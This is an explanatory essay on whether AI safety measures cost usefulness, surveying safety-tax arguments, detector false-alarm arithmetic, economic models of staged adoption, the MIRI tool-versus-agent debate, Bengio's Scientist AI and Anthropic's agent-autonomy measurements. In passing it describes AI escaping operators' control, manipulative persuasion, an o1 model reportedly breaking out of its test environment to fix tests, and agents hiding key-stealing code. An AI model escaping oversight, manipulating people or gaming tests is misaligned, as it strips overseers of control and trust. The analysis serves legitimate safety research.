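Gooen also suggests training cheaper agents on the expensive agents' judgements, and possibly requiring that only vetted, perhaps government-approved, agents make certain sensitive decisions in AI development. If he is right, techniques that multiply costs by 10 or 100 are worth researching, even though no company could afford to use them everywhere.

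Customers can't always be relied on to pick the expensive agent. They will pay for it when they would lose a lot themselves, such as when moving their own database, but they have much less reason to when the damage would fall on strangers.

Competitive pressure also remains. The average cost rises by only 10%, but a customer with a dangerous task pays 100 times as much and can take that task to a less careful developer. If the developer spreads the cost over all its customers, everyone pays 10% more, and Leike thought even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market. The idea works best where one organisation controls both the task and the safeguard, as when an AI company decides which agents may change its own training code.

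Gooen raises two objections to his own idea. One is that it is obvious, since people already spend more on safety when the stakes are higher. The other is that risk might be spread so widely across tasks that nobody could isolate it. He doesn't expect this if people make decent efforts, but says he could be convinced otherwise.

A commenter asked whether Gooen ranked the "top n% of tasks" by risk or by capability, and said developers already take both into account. They run classifiers on every prompt to look for dangerous requests, and they put fewer controls on Anthropic's small model Haiku than on its far more capable Mythos. The commenter added that nobody checks tiny models that run on a home computer. Gooen replied that he meant tasks where it is really important for the AI to be robust, such as work on a company's live database, and even more so if the database concerns nuclear weapons.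 He said the classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous questions, such as how to make a bomb.

His reply separates misuse from accidents and disobedience. A request to update a weapons database may be legitimate, so a filter for harmful requests would let it through.

In Cotton-Barratt's account, the safety tax changes as AI improves, which further complicates this view. If more capable systems take on more critical work, the share of tasks that need expensive treatment will grow. If that share were 5%, and each of those tasks cost a hundred times as much, the whole system would cost about six times as much.

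### What happens when the detector makes mistakes

Gooen's 10% assumes that the developer knows exactly which tasks are dangerous. Suppose instead that it relies on a detector that catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If 0.1% of tasks are dangerous, 100,000 tasks divide up as follows (the error rates are invented):

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
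| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector flags about 1.09% of tasks, almost 11 times the share that is dangerous. If each flagged task costs 100 times as much, the total cost is 1 + 0.01089 × 99 ≈ 2.08 times the original. The safety tax rises from 10% to 108%, and about 92% of the extra money is spent on harmless tasks.

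Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that the false alarm rate limits the performance of systems that watch for break-ins. Break-ins are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary traffic produces more alarms than the attacks do. The University of Texas at Austin's lecture notes *Intrusion Detection* give an example in which 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time. In that case, too, about 92% of the alarms are false. The notes add that people may ignore or switch off a system that raises too many false alarms.

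The developer could get back to a 10% tax by improving the detector until it wrongly flags only one harmless task in 10,000, a hundred times fewer than before. It could also keep the detector and use a treatment that multiplies the cost of a task by 10 instead of 100, though this would probably protect less well.

It could also add a second check. Suppose this check costs five times as much as an ordinary task, clears 95% of the false alarms and still flags 95% of the dangerous tasks that reach it. Only about 135 of the 100,000 tasks would get the full treatment, and the total cost would rise by about 19%. But the two checks together would catch only about 86% of the dangerous tasks, and these figures assume that whatever causes errors in the first check doesn't also cause them in the second.

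A detector's misses matter as much as its false alarms. In the ranking example, the payments deployment had an expected harm of 1. If a detector misses tasks that cause a tenth of that harm, the 0.1 that remains is about nine times the combined harm from the other two deployments, however well the tasks it catches are treated.

Gooen's second method largely avoids this problem. If only one agent can send money, every payment has to go through it, so the developer doesn't need a classifier to guess which tasks involve payments. Harmless payments will also get the expensive safeguards, but the company can count them in advance and decide whether it can afford this. The method doesn't help when the danger doesn't depend on a permission. For example, someone who wants help with a weapon needs only an answer, and a student may ask the same question.

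For misuse, Gooen's argument requires precise detection as well as concentrated risk. For accidents and disobedient agents, a developer can often limit access instead of relying on detection, as long as it knows which kinds of access are dangerous.

### Starting where harm would be small

So far the developer has known roughly how dangerous each deployment is. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman asked what society should do when it doesn't know this yet. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. They make five main assumptions:

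- The new technology improves faster than the old one.
- It may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether this will happen.
- After a disaster, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how good the technology is. Some sectors suffer more than others, but in the main version of the model the damage is at least as large as what the sector produces with it.
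- Some sectors can't switch back after a disaster. As an example, the economists suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that these harm learning.
- People learn about the danger by waiting. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

A planner who cares about total output minus damage should let sector i adopt the technology when the extra output now is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

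αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δᵢ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the gain in output. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology leads to a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the loss if it can't. The first term is the old technology's output, which the sector gives up for good, and the second is the amount by which the damage δᵢ exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ converts future losses into present ones.

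If sectors differ only in δᵢ, those with the least damage meet the condition first. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so sectors with greater damage also come to meet the condition.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an old technology that grows by 2% a year and a new one that grows by either 2.6% or 3.8%. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser harms. The disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average if it is coming, half of the sectors can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Putting these figures into their formula gives the following path:

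| Years without a disaster | Probability of disaster | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using the technology, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Except in the early years, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. It would do more damage in a disaster, because damage grows with its quality. Delaying it also sacrifices relatively little, because more of its benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only when the damage is large; in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

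The example supports starting with low-harm uses, but not the claim that most uses are low-harm. Its damage is spread fairly evenly, so if every sector adopted, the safest 90% would still suffer 84% of the total damage. Suppose instead that damage was equal to output in nine sectors out of ten and five times output in the tenth. By the same formula, with 2.6% growth, the nine could adopt after about 18 years and the tenth after about 43. Concentrating the harm this way brings most of the benefit forward by decades, but the wait is still long because even the safest sectors here could do serious damage.

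### Why companies may choose a different order

Without intervention, companies in the model adopt too quickly because they count only the damage they bear themselves. In one example, companies count the square root of the full damage, so a sector with damage of 4 acts as if the damage were 2. With 2.6% growth, the sector adopts after about 29 years instead of about 40.

Companies may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Such a company might be among the first to adopt AI even though it should be among the last.

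A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that companies there ignore. A single rate can slow adoption everywhere but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. The alternative, which the economists call a regulatory sandbox, lets sectors below a certain level of damage adopt freely and makes the others wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation if companies in every sector ignore part of the damage. They see a similar approach in the proposal for the EU's AI Act, which had stricter rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement.

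Some high-stakes fields already adopt AI slowly without a rule requiring it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, organisations that predict crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment mostly use decades-old statistical methods, and safety is a major reason. Testing a more complex model may miss serious failures because it is hard to anticipate every situation in which the model would be used. These organisations probably bear more of the blame for a bad prediction than a social media company does for disinformation.

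### Can people learn about the danger by waiting?

Acemoglu and Lensman list several limits of their model. It treats society as risk-neutral, which matters a lot if the disaster could be human extinction. It leaves out choices about how to use the technology, and they note that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse. Nobody knows the right values for most of the parameters, so 40 or 60 years is an illustration rather than a forecast.

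The assumption that people learn just as fast without using the technology has drawn the most criticism. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), an early response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued that early adoption may help people learn, especially if it is selective. It also noted that rival countries may have worse safety procedures, and that a regulator might push development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

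Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, worked out what changes if harms show up only in use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and the planner thinks there is a 35% chance that it is (these figures are invented). Adopting it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. But if use reveals any harm, the planner can drop the technology, and if there is none, which has a 65% chance, the second period brings 1. Ignoring discounting, the total is −0.4 + 0.65 = 0.25, so it's worth adopting the technology to find out. Without the chance to learn, the planner should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 25%. With it, the limit rises to 40%. (The threshold in the 2024 draft has a minus sign where the payoff formula implies a plus,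 which would make the limit higher still.)

Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects more benefit than harm should be more cautious, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. A planner who expects slightly more harm than benefit may still want a limited trial because of what it could reveal. Gans thinks laboratory tests can find a product's direct effects but may miss what happens once people change their behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless at first but have broader effects after release.

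Starting with the safest deployments also limits what people can learn from using AI. Years of using it to correct spelling will reveal little about what happens when an agent can empty a bank account. If people can learn about dangerous uses only by trying them, someone has to try them on a small scale.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule for such trials. The regulator either allows a release or requires a test with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the system. They prefer this to a tax because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else about the harm, and the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs. In their model, a trial that is too small may produce no information. If a million users were enough to guarantee information, and the chance of learning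 something were proportional to the square root of the number of users, a trial with 10,000 people would have only a 10% chance of producing any information.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the paper, many people thought it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example.

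## The view that usefulness and danger come from the same abilities

Keeping an AI away from dangerous uses, or testing those uses on a few people first, only makes sense if the AI is safe while it does everything else. People who hold the third view doubt that very capable systems would meet this condition, because they think an AI able to do the most valuable work would be dangerous whatever task its developer gave it.

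In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online supplement to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the abilities that make AI useful also make it dangerous. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI that far surpasses people.

### Why "just talking" may not be safe

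Yudkowsky and Soares were answering a proposal they had heard years earlier from senior people in AI, that companies keep building more capable AI but use it only in ways that don't look dangerous. For example, an AI with great rhetorical skill could persuade politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development. It would only have to talk, so nobody would need to give it robots or a biology laboratory.

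They dislike the idea on ethical grounds because such an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. They also think people in the field should talk to lawmakers honestly themselves, and say officials in Washington have been surprisingly receptive.

Their technical objection starts from how hard the task is. If one world leader came out of a meeting with the AI holding completely different views, few others would agree to meet it. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to predict how people might react to each thing it could say, and steer the conversation towards an outcome that is very hard to reach. This requires a detailed understanding of people and, because people talk about everything from money to war, a broad understanding of the world.

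Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a developer can't confine this understanding to one purpose. Developers train an AI instead of writing out its reasoning, so they can't specify that it may use an ability only for predicting politicians. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the way an AI trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones. Similarly, an AI that can plan its way past a suspicious politician can probably plan its way past the staff who supervise it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask how anyone could build an AI that capable without it noticing that escaping its operators' control would serve its goals.

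The proposal therefore faces a dilemma. If good arguments are enough to persuade politicians, people can present them now. If persuasion takes much more than that, the AI needs an ability that is dangerous in itself.

The comparison with cars shows that abilities carry over from one task to another. It doesn't show that limits on access would fail, or that an AI will use its abilities against its operators, which also requires goals that conflict with theirs. An agent that understands banking still can't send money without permission unless it finds a way round the limit, such as persuading someone to remove it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who operate it. The objection is therefore strong for an AI that persuades and plans better than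 any human, but weak for one that only corrects spelling.

### An AI that only outputs proofs

Some proposals would limit AI much more tightly. In one, people choose a mathematical statement, the AI writes a proof or disproof, and a simple program that everyone trusts checks each step. People would hardly need to read the AI's output, so the AI would have little opportunity to manipulate them.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that people could learn new things this way, but they ask which statement, once proved, would stop the next AI from getting hold of a biology laboratory and ruining the future. They describe two kinds of answer.

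One answer is a worldwide ban on every AI that does anything except produce proofs. They accept that this might work, but say the ban would be what prevented the catastrophe, and the proofs would contribute nothing. The other answer is that somebody will eventually think of an important enough statement to prove. They reply that finding the statement is the hard part. Nobody can ask for a proof of "I am safe to use", because it isn't a mathematical statement. If researchers could define AI safety in precise mathematics, they would understand intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI themselves.

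How useful the proof-only AI is depends on its purpose. A bank could specify precisely that its payment software must never transfer more than a customer's balance, and a proof that the software meets this requirement could save the bank a lot of money. Nobody can yet specify "this AI will not harm humanity" as precisely. The proof-only AI could therefore be both safe and valuable to the bank while doing nothing about the danger that concerns MIRI.

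Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that vagueness hides this tension in many proposals, whose supporters describe the AI as working in a tiny domain when asked about safety but as changing the world when asked about benefits.

They compare ChatGPT with the chess computer Deep Blue. Computers surpassed people at chess in the 1990s with little effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT led people to expect a large economic shift. They attribute this to ChatGPT's generality, and expect any AI that could reshape the world on its own to be even more general.

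Two systems are not much evidence for a general rule, and some narrow systems have considerable value. Google Maps plans routes for drivers around the world, and Bengio and colleagues cite the protein-structure system AlphaFold as scientific progress that didn't require an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept both examples, because neither system would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. But their claim is about preventing catastrophe, so the comparison with ChatGPT, which is about economic value, doesn't support it very well either.

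### The debate about tool AI

The question of whether AI can be intelligent without being dangerous predates chatbots. People repeatedly asked Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, to assess the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

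His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Both kinds of AI begin with the same calculation:

1. Find the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given the data D.
2. A tool then explains A and its likely effects to the user, while an agent carries A out.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which version of the second to write. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this and expected AGI to work the same way. He thought a tool version would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent, and could help researchers work out how to make agents safe.

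Karnofsky answered several objections. If a tool needed more data, he argued, it could recommend that people collect the data instead of collecting it itself. Someone might still build an agent to gain power over rivals, but he thought a person that reckless would probably ignore any theory of safe agents too. He concluded that the world would need security measures to stop such people.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that finding a plan and explaining it to the user both involve serious hidden problems. An AI can't compare all possible plans, so it has to search for a good one, and the plan it finds depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. Explaining the plan is also hard. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that codes for a cancer-curing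 protein, people may be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted.

Programmers could try to reward an AI for explanations that leave people with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky gives an example, borrowed from a commenter, of how this can fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If programmers instead reward good outcomes regardless of accuracy, the AI may tell people falsehoods that lead them to the outcome it scores highest.

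Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more detailed procedure. The program would print its plan and answer questions about it using fixed methods that didn't try to maximise anything. People would study the answers, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry out the plan by other means. They would automate more only after many successful rounds. He preferred this to developing a theory of safety before anyone had a working AGI to test it on.

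Yudkowsky answered that the mathematical model of AGI they were discussing allowed goals only about what the AI observes, and that nobody knew how to give it goals about the outside world. He also doubted that a fixed method could explain a superhuman plan without considering which statements people would misunderstand. Karnofsky's method works when people can evaluate the plan, but it offers much less protection when they can't, and a superhuman planner would be most valuable for those plans.

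*Tools want to become agents* (2014) argues that when someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because it is one of the available resources and perhaps the most powerful one. The user can refuse, but would give up some of the benefit.

### Do agents outcompete tools?

Even if tool AIs are safer, people may not settle for them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are worth more to their users and become more intelligent.

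The economic reason is mostly about delay. Suppose human approval takes a fraction h of the time a job used to take, and an AI does everything else s times as fast. Then, compared with the original:

time needed = h + (1 − h) / s

If human approval took 10% of the original time and the AI does the rest 10 times as fast, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 19% as long as before, and approval takes up just over half of that. If the AI is 100 times as fast, the job takes 10.9% as long, and approval takes up 92% of that. The job can never be more than 10 times as fast as before while a human must approve it, so a company gains more by removing the human as the AI gets better.

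Gwern also doubts that human approval always makes a system better. In "advanced chess", people play with help from programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. People who follow an AI's recommendations every day can also lose the skill they need to check them.

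The second reason is that AI learns better when it can choose what to do. Gwern lists systems that choose which part of an image to study, how long to work on a problem and which examples to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by imitating human games, but surpassed people only after playing against itself. Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only give advice. He notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

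These two reasons have different consequences for safety. An AI can choose training images or play practice games without access to a bank account, so a developer could allow the kinds of agency that improve learning and still restrict what the AI does in the world. The pressure to remove those restrictions is economic. Even under that pressure, a company can choose something between a pure adviser and a fully autonomous agent, such as an agent that pays small invoices alone but needs approval for large ones.

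Developers have since moved toward building agents, as Gwern predicted. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says they are doing so because it makes business sense and their users want agents. The same page describes OpenAI's o1 model breaking out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The line between tools and agents also turned out to be less clear than Karnofsky hoped. Gwern had thought the risk of a tool behaving like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate one.

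### Many modest contributions

Paul Christiano accepts much of MIRI's view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the time between weak and very strong AI may be short. He also expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial success would not require them to solve it before it was too late.

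Christiano disagrees that safety depends on one decisive use of AI, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act". He thinks aligned AI can reduce the risk in several smaller ways: by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

Small contributions can add up to a large reduction in risk only if they reach the main sources of danger. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 separate contributions each removed 5% of the remaining risk. None would look decisive alone, but together they would leave about 36% of the original risk, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If half of the original risk came from a problem that none of them affected, and they reduced the other half at the same rate, about 68% would remain.

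Christiano gives several reasons to expect useful help before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous:

- AI will be able to suggest ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes, in a small way, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.
- Early systems will probably complete impressive projects by combining many smaller skills, which developers can train with quick feedback. At first many people will work alongside them.
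- In almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people may be able to use ideas they couldn't have had themselves.
- Developers can train AI mainly for research and give it tools for research. It may therefore become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at manipulating people.

The last two points contradict MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some tasks, including alignment research, would require an AI that was already aligned, and they think people would struggle to tell whether a blueprint for a radically new technology was safe. Each side can point to cases that support it, since a proof is very easy to check, while the effects of a new technology may take years to appear. It therefore matters how easily people can check alignment research itself, and success in other fields doesn't settle that.

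*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* says the two disagree mostly about how hard it is to stop at an AI that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. Developers can get a lot of help from such an AI if they can stay at that level for years, but if they pass through it in a few months, no one may have time to benefit, even if AI is useful before it is dangerous.

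### Separate services and a scientist without goals

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler proposed that people use many AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of one general agent. A company might use one service to design a component, another to test it and a third to estimate its cost. Gwern summarises Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. But in a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, Drexler says the importance of the dangers of agents is "assumed, not debated".

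If Drexler is right about the economics, competition will favour the safer arrangement, and Gwern's main argument fails. But dividing work between services creates new risks, because each service may be safe while the system connecting them makes decisions nobody checks.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI agent is dangerous only if it has all three components of agency: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have very limited ways to act and no goals. People would use it to speed up research, check the actions of other AIs, and help build smarter AI safely.

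The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. It weights each theory by how probable the data make it:

probability of an answer = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + …

Each w is the probability of a theory, and each p is the probability of the answer if that theory is true. Suppose two theories of how a drug works have probabilities of 70% and 30%. The first gives the drug a 90% chance of helping a certain patient, and the second gives it 20%. The overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. The AI could then suggest an experiment for which the theories predict different results. People would carry it out, add the result to the data and repeat the process.

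Bengio and colleagues would train the system on fixed data, so that changing the real world could never improve its score. It would keep no memory between questions. People could also ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which removes any reason to choose a prediction for its effects. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's preference for short theories to work against hidden goals, because each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, and ten extra bits make it 1,024 times lower.

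As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This could make agents safer without requiring a human to approve every action. It would still slow them down somewhat, and its value would depend on how accurate its estimates were.

The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no experiments with a finished system. It says that real systems would only approximate the ideal, and that more research is needed on whether agency could emerge anyway. The paper also acknowledges that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. Even without this, a user could ask for help with a biological weapon or political propaganda. Removing the AI's goals addresses the danger that it acts against its operators, but does much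 less to stop people from using it to do harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a very capable AI will have goals of some kind, but Bengio and colleagues think careful training can prevent this. If Bengio and colleagues are right, the broad understanding that MIRI considers dangerous could be much safer in an AI without goals.

### Useful for what?

Some of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "useful". MIRI asks whether an AI could help prevent other developers from destroying the world. Gwern and Drexler ask which systems will succeed economically. Bengio and colleagues mean scientific progress, including in healthcare, although they also hope that the benefits of safe AI would make it easier for countries to agree on rules for dangerous AI. Christiano uses MIRI's standard but counts partial reductions in risk as useful.

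An AI that discovers a cure for a disease would be very useful by most people's standards but might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. So MIRI could be right that no safe AI can end the danger, even if most of the economic value comes from safe deployments. Conversely, a slow research assistant that few companies would buy could greatly reduce the risk if it helped solve alignment.

If "useful" means valuable to users or developers, as it ordinarily does, MIRI's argument about preventing catastrophe has little relevance to most deployments. Gwern's argument applies more directly, because companies that use AI to save labour have a reason to give it more autonomy.

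### Where the three views disagree about facts

The remaining disagreements are factual, and researchers can investigate at least some of them with current systems. The table gives each view in its strong form, though many people hold a mix of them.

| Question | Safety costs usefulness | Most useful deployments carry little risk | The same abilities bring both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is the risk? | Spread widely enough that ordinary uses need safeguards too | A few uses carry nearly all of it | It grows with the AI's abilities, even in harmless-looking uses |
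| What do safeguards cost? | Enough to put careful developers at a disadvantage | A lot for a few tasks, little on average | For the most capable AI, much of what makes it valuable |
| Can developers separate out the dangerous uses? | Only by losing some harmless ones | Yes, with good detectors or limits on access | Not if the AI can get round the limits |
| Do uses that look safe stay safe? | Only if spending on safety keeps up | Usually | Not as the AI becomes more capable |
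| Where does the value lie? | Partly in speed and autonomy that safeguards reduce | Mostly in ordinary, low-risk work | Mostly in general and autonomous systems |

Measurements of today's deployments can show which column describes them best, but they are weaker evidence about MIRI's main claim, which concerns AI far more capable than people. Developers may still learn something about that claim before such AI exists. If AI with restricted access and close supervision made substantial progress on alignment research, that would support Christiano's view. MIRI's argument would become harder to dismiss if systems repeatedly got around their restrictions while doing work that looked harmless.

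## How risk is spread across tasks and settings

Nobody has measured the expected harm of every deployment, so researchers use indirect measures to study how concentrated the risk is. Some count agents' actions, some rate the tasks that make up an occupation, and some test whether AI helps with one kind of catastrophe. Their results can seem to contradict each other, partly because "most uses" may refer to actions, tasks or whole products.

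### A million actions by agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that the company's customers run on its Claude models. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy is low if the agent seems to be following explicit instructions and high if it seems to be working independently.

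The vast majority of the calls were low-risk. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

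Anthropic also grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with unusually high risk or autonomy:

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
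| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

In this sample, riskier tasks didn't tend to involve more autonomy. Agents check computer systems with hardly any supervision, and little can go wrong, while moving chemicals is risky even when an agent follows instructions closely. Few groups combined high risk with high autonomy. Gwern expected companies to want autonomous agents, and many of the autonomous agents in the sample could do little damage.

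Some of the scores are doubtful. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. If they were, a score of 2.2 seems low for an agent that could lose someone's savings. Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions and doesn't treat them as precise measurements.

The study also counts actions, and a small share of them can cause most of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary tool call causes one cent of expected harm and an irreversible one causes €10. The 0.8% of calls that are irreversible would then account for 89% of the harm. This would strongly support the second view, because a developer could concentrate its safeguards on fewer than one call in a hundred. But if an irreversible call caused only 10 cents of harm, those calls would account for about 7%, and safeguards for them alone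 would achieve little. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

Looking at calls one at a time can also make an agent's work seem safer than it is. If a job takes 40 calls and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call is 1 − 0.992⁴⁰, or about 27%. This assumes the calls are independent. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster, so most jobs have none and a few have many. An agent can also do damage through steps that each look harmless, such as reading a customer list, compressing it and uploading it to the wrong place. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the calls from its customers' agents into sessions, so the study couldn't detect this kind of damage.

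The data have other weaknesses. Counting security tests as real attacks exaggerates the risk, while leaving out groups of actions that only a few customers perform, as Anthropic does for privacy, probably hides some of it. Jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file, count for more than jobs that an agent finishes in two or three calls. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and people may use other companies' agents differently.

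### Less supervision for harder tasks

Overall, 73% of tool calls had some human involvement, but the share was lower for harder tasks. It was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages handles text written by humans, but those humans aren't supervising it.

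Anthropic suggests two reasons for the difference. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who supervise differently. The company could observe experience only in its own programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

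Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving actions. That conclusion is plausible for software, where people can run tests and review code before releasing it. This kind of supervision works less well for irreversible actions, because stepping in after a payment has left the account is too late.

The agent does some of the supervising itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. Asking questions also doesn't protect against an agent that knowingly breaks its instructions, because it has no doubt to resolve.

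Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest ones grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A person who leaves an agent alone for 45 minutes is much less likely to catch a mistake in time than one who watches it for 45 seconds.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people supervised AI agents varied with trust and time pressure as well as risk and complexity. Trust and time pressure can reduce supervision without making the task safer. One participant said that following an agent too closely turned its user into "more of a maintainer of AI", which defeats the purpose of using an agent.

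*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every step in a long chain of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, an agent that needed approval only for irreversible actions would stop on average once every 125 calls. This should take much less of people's time than approving every action, if the operator can tell in advance which actions are irreversible.

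### What people use Claude for

Most occupations still make little use of AI. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) reports AI exposure scores for 756 occupations, based on Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude. The median score was 0, and only 67 occupations, about 9%, scored above 0.30. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.745, followed by customer service representatives, data entry keyers, medical records specialists and market research analysts. All five work mainly with text, code or records. Little of that work sounds dangerous, although an error in a medical record can hurt a patient.

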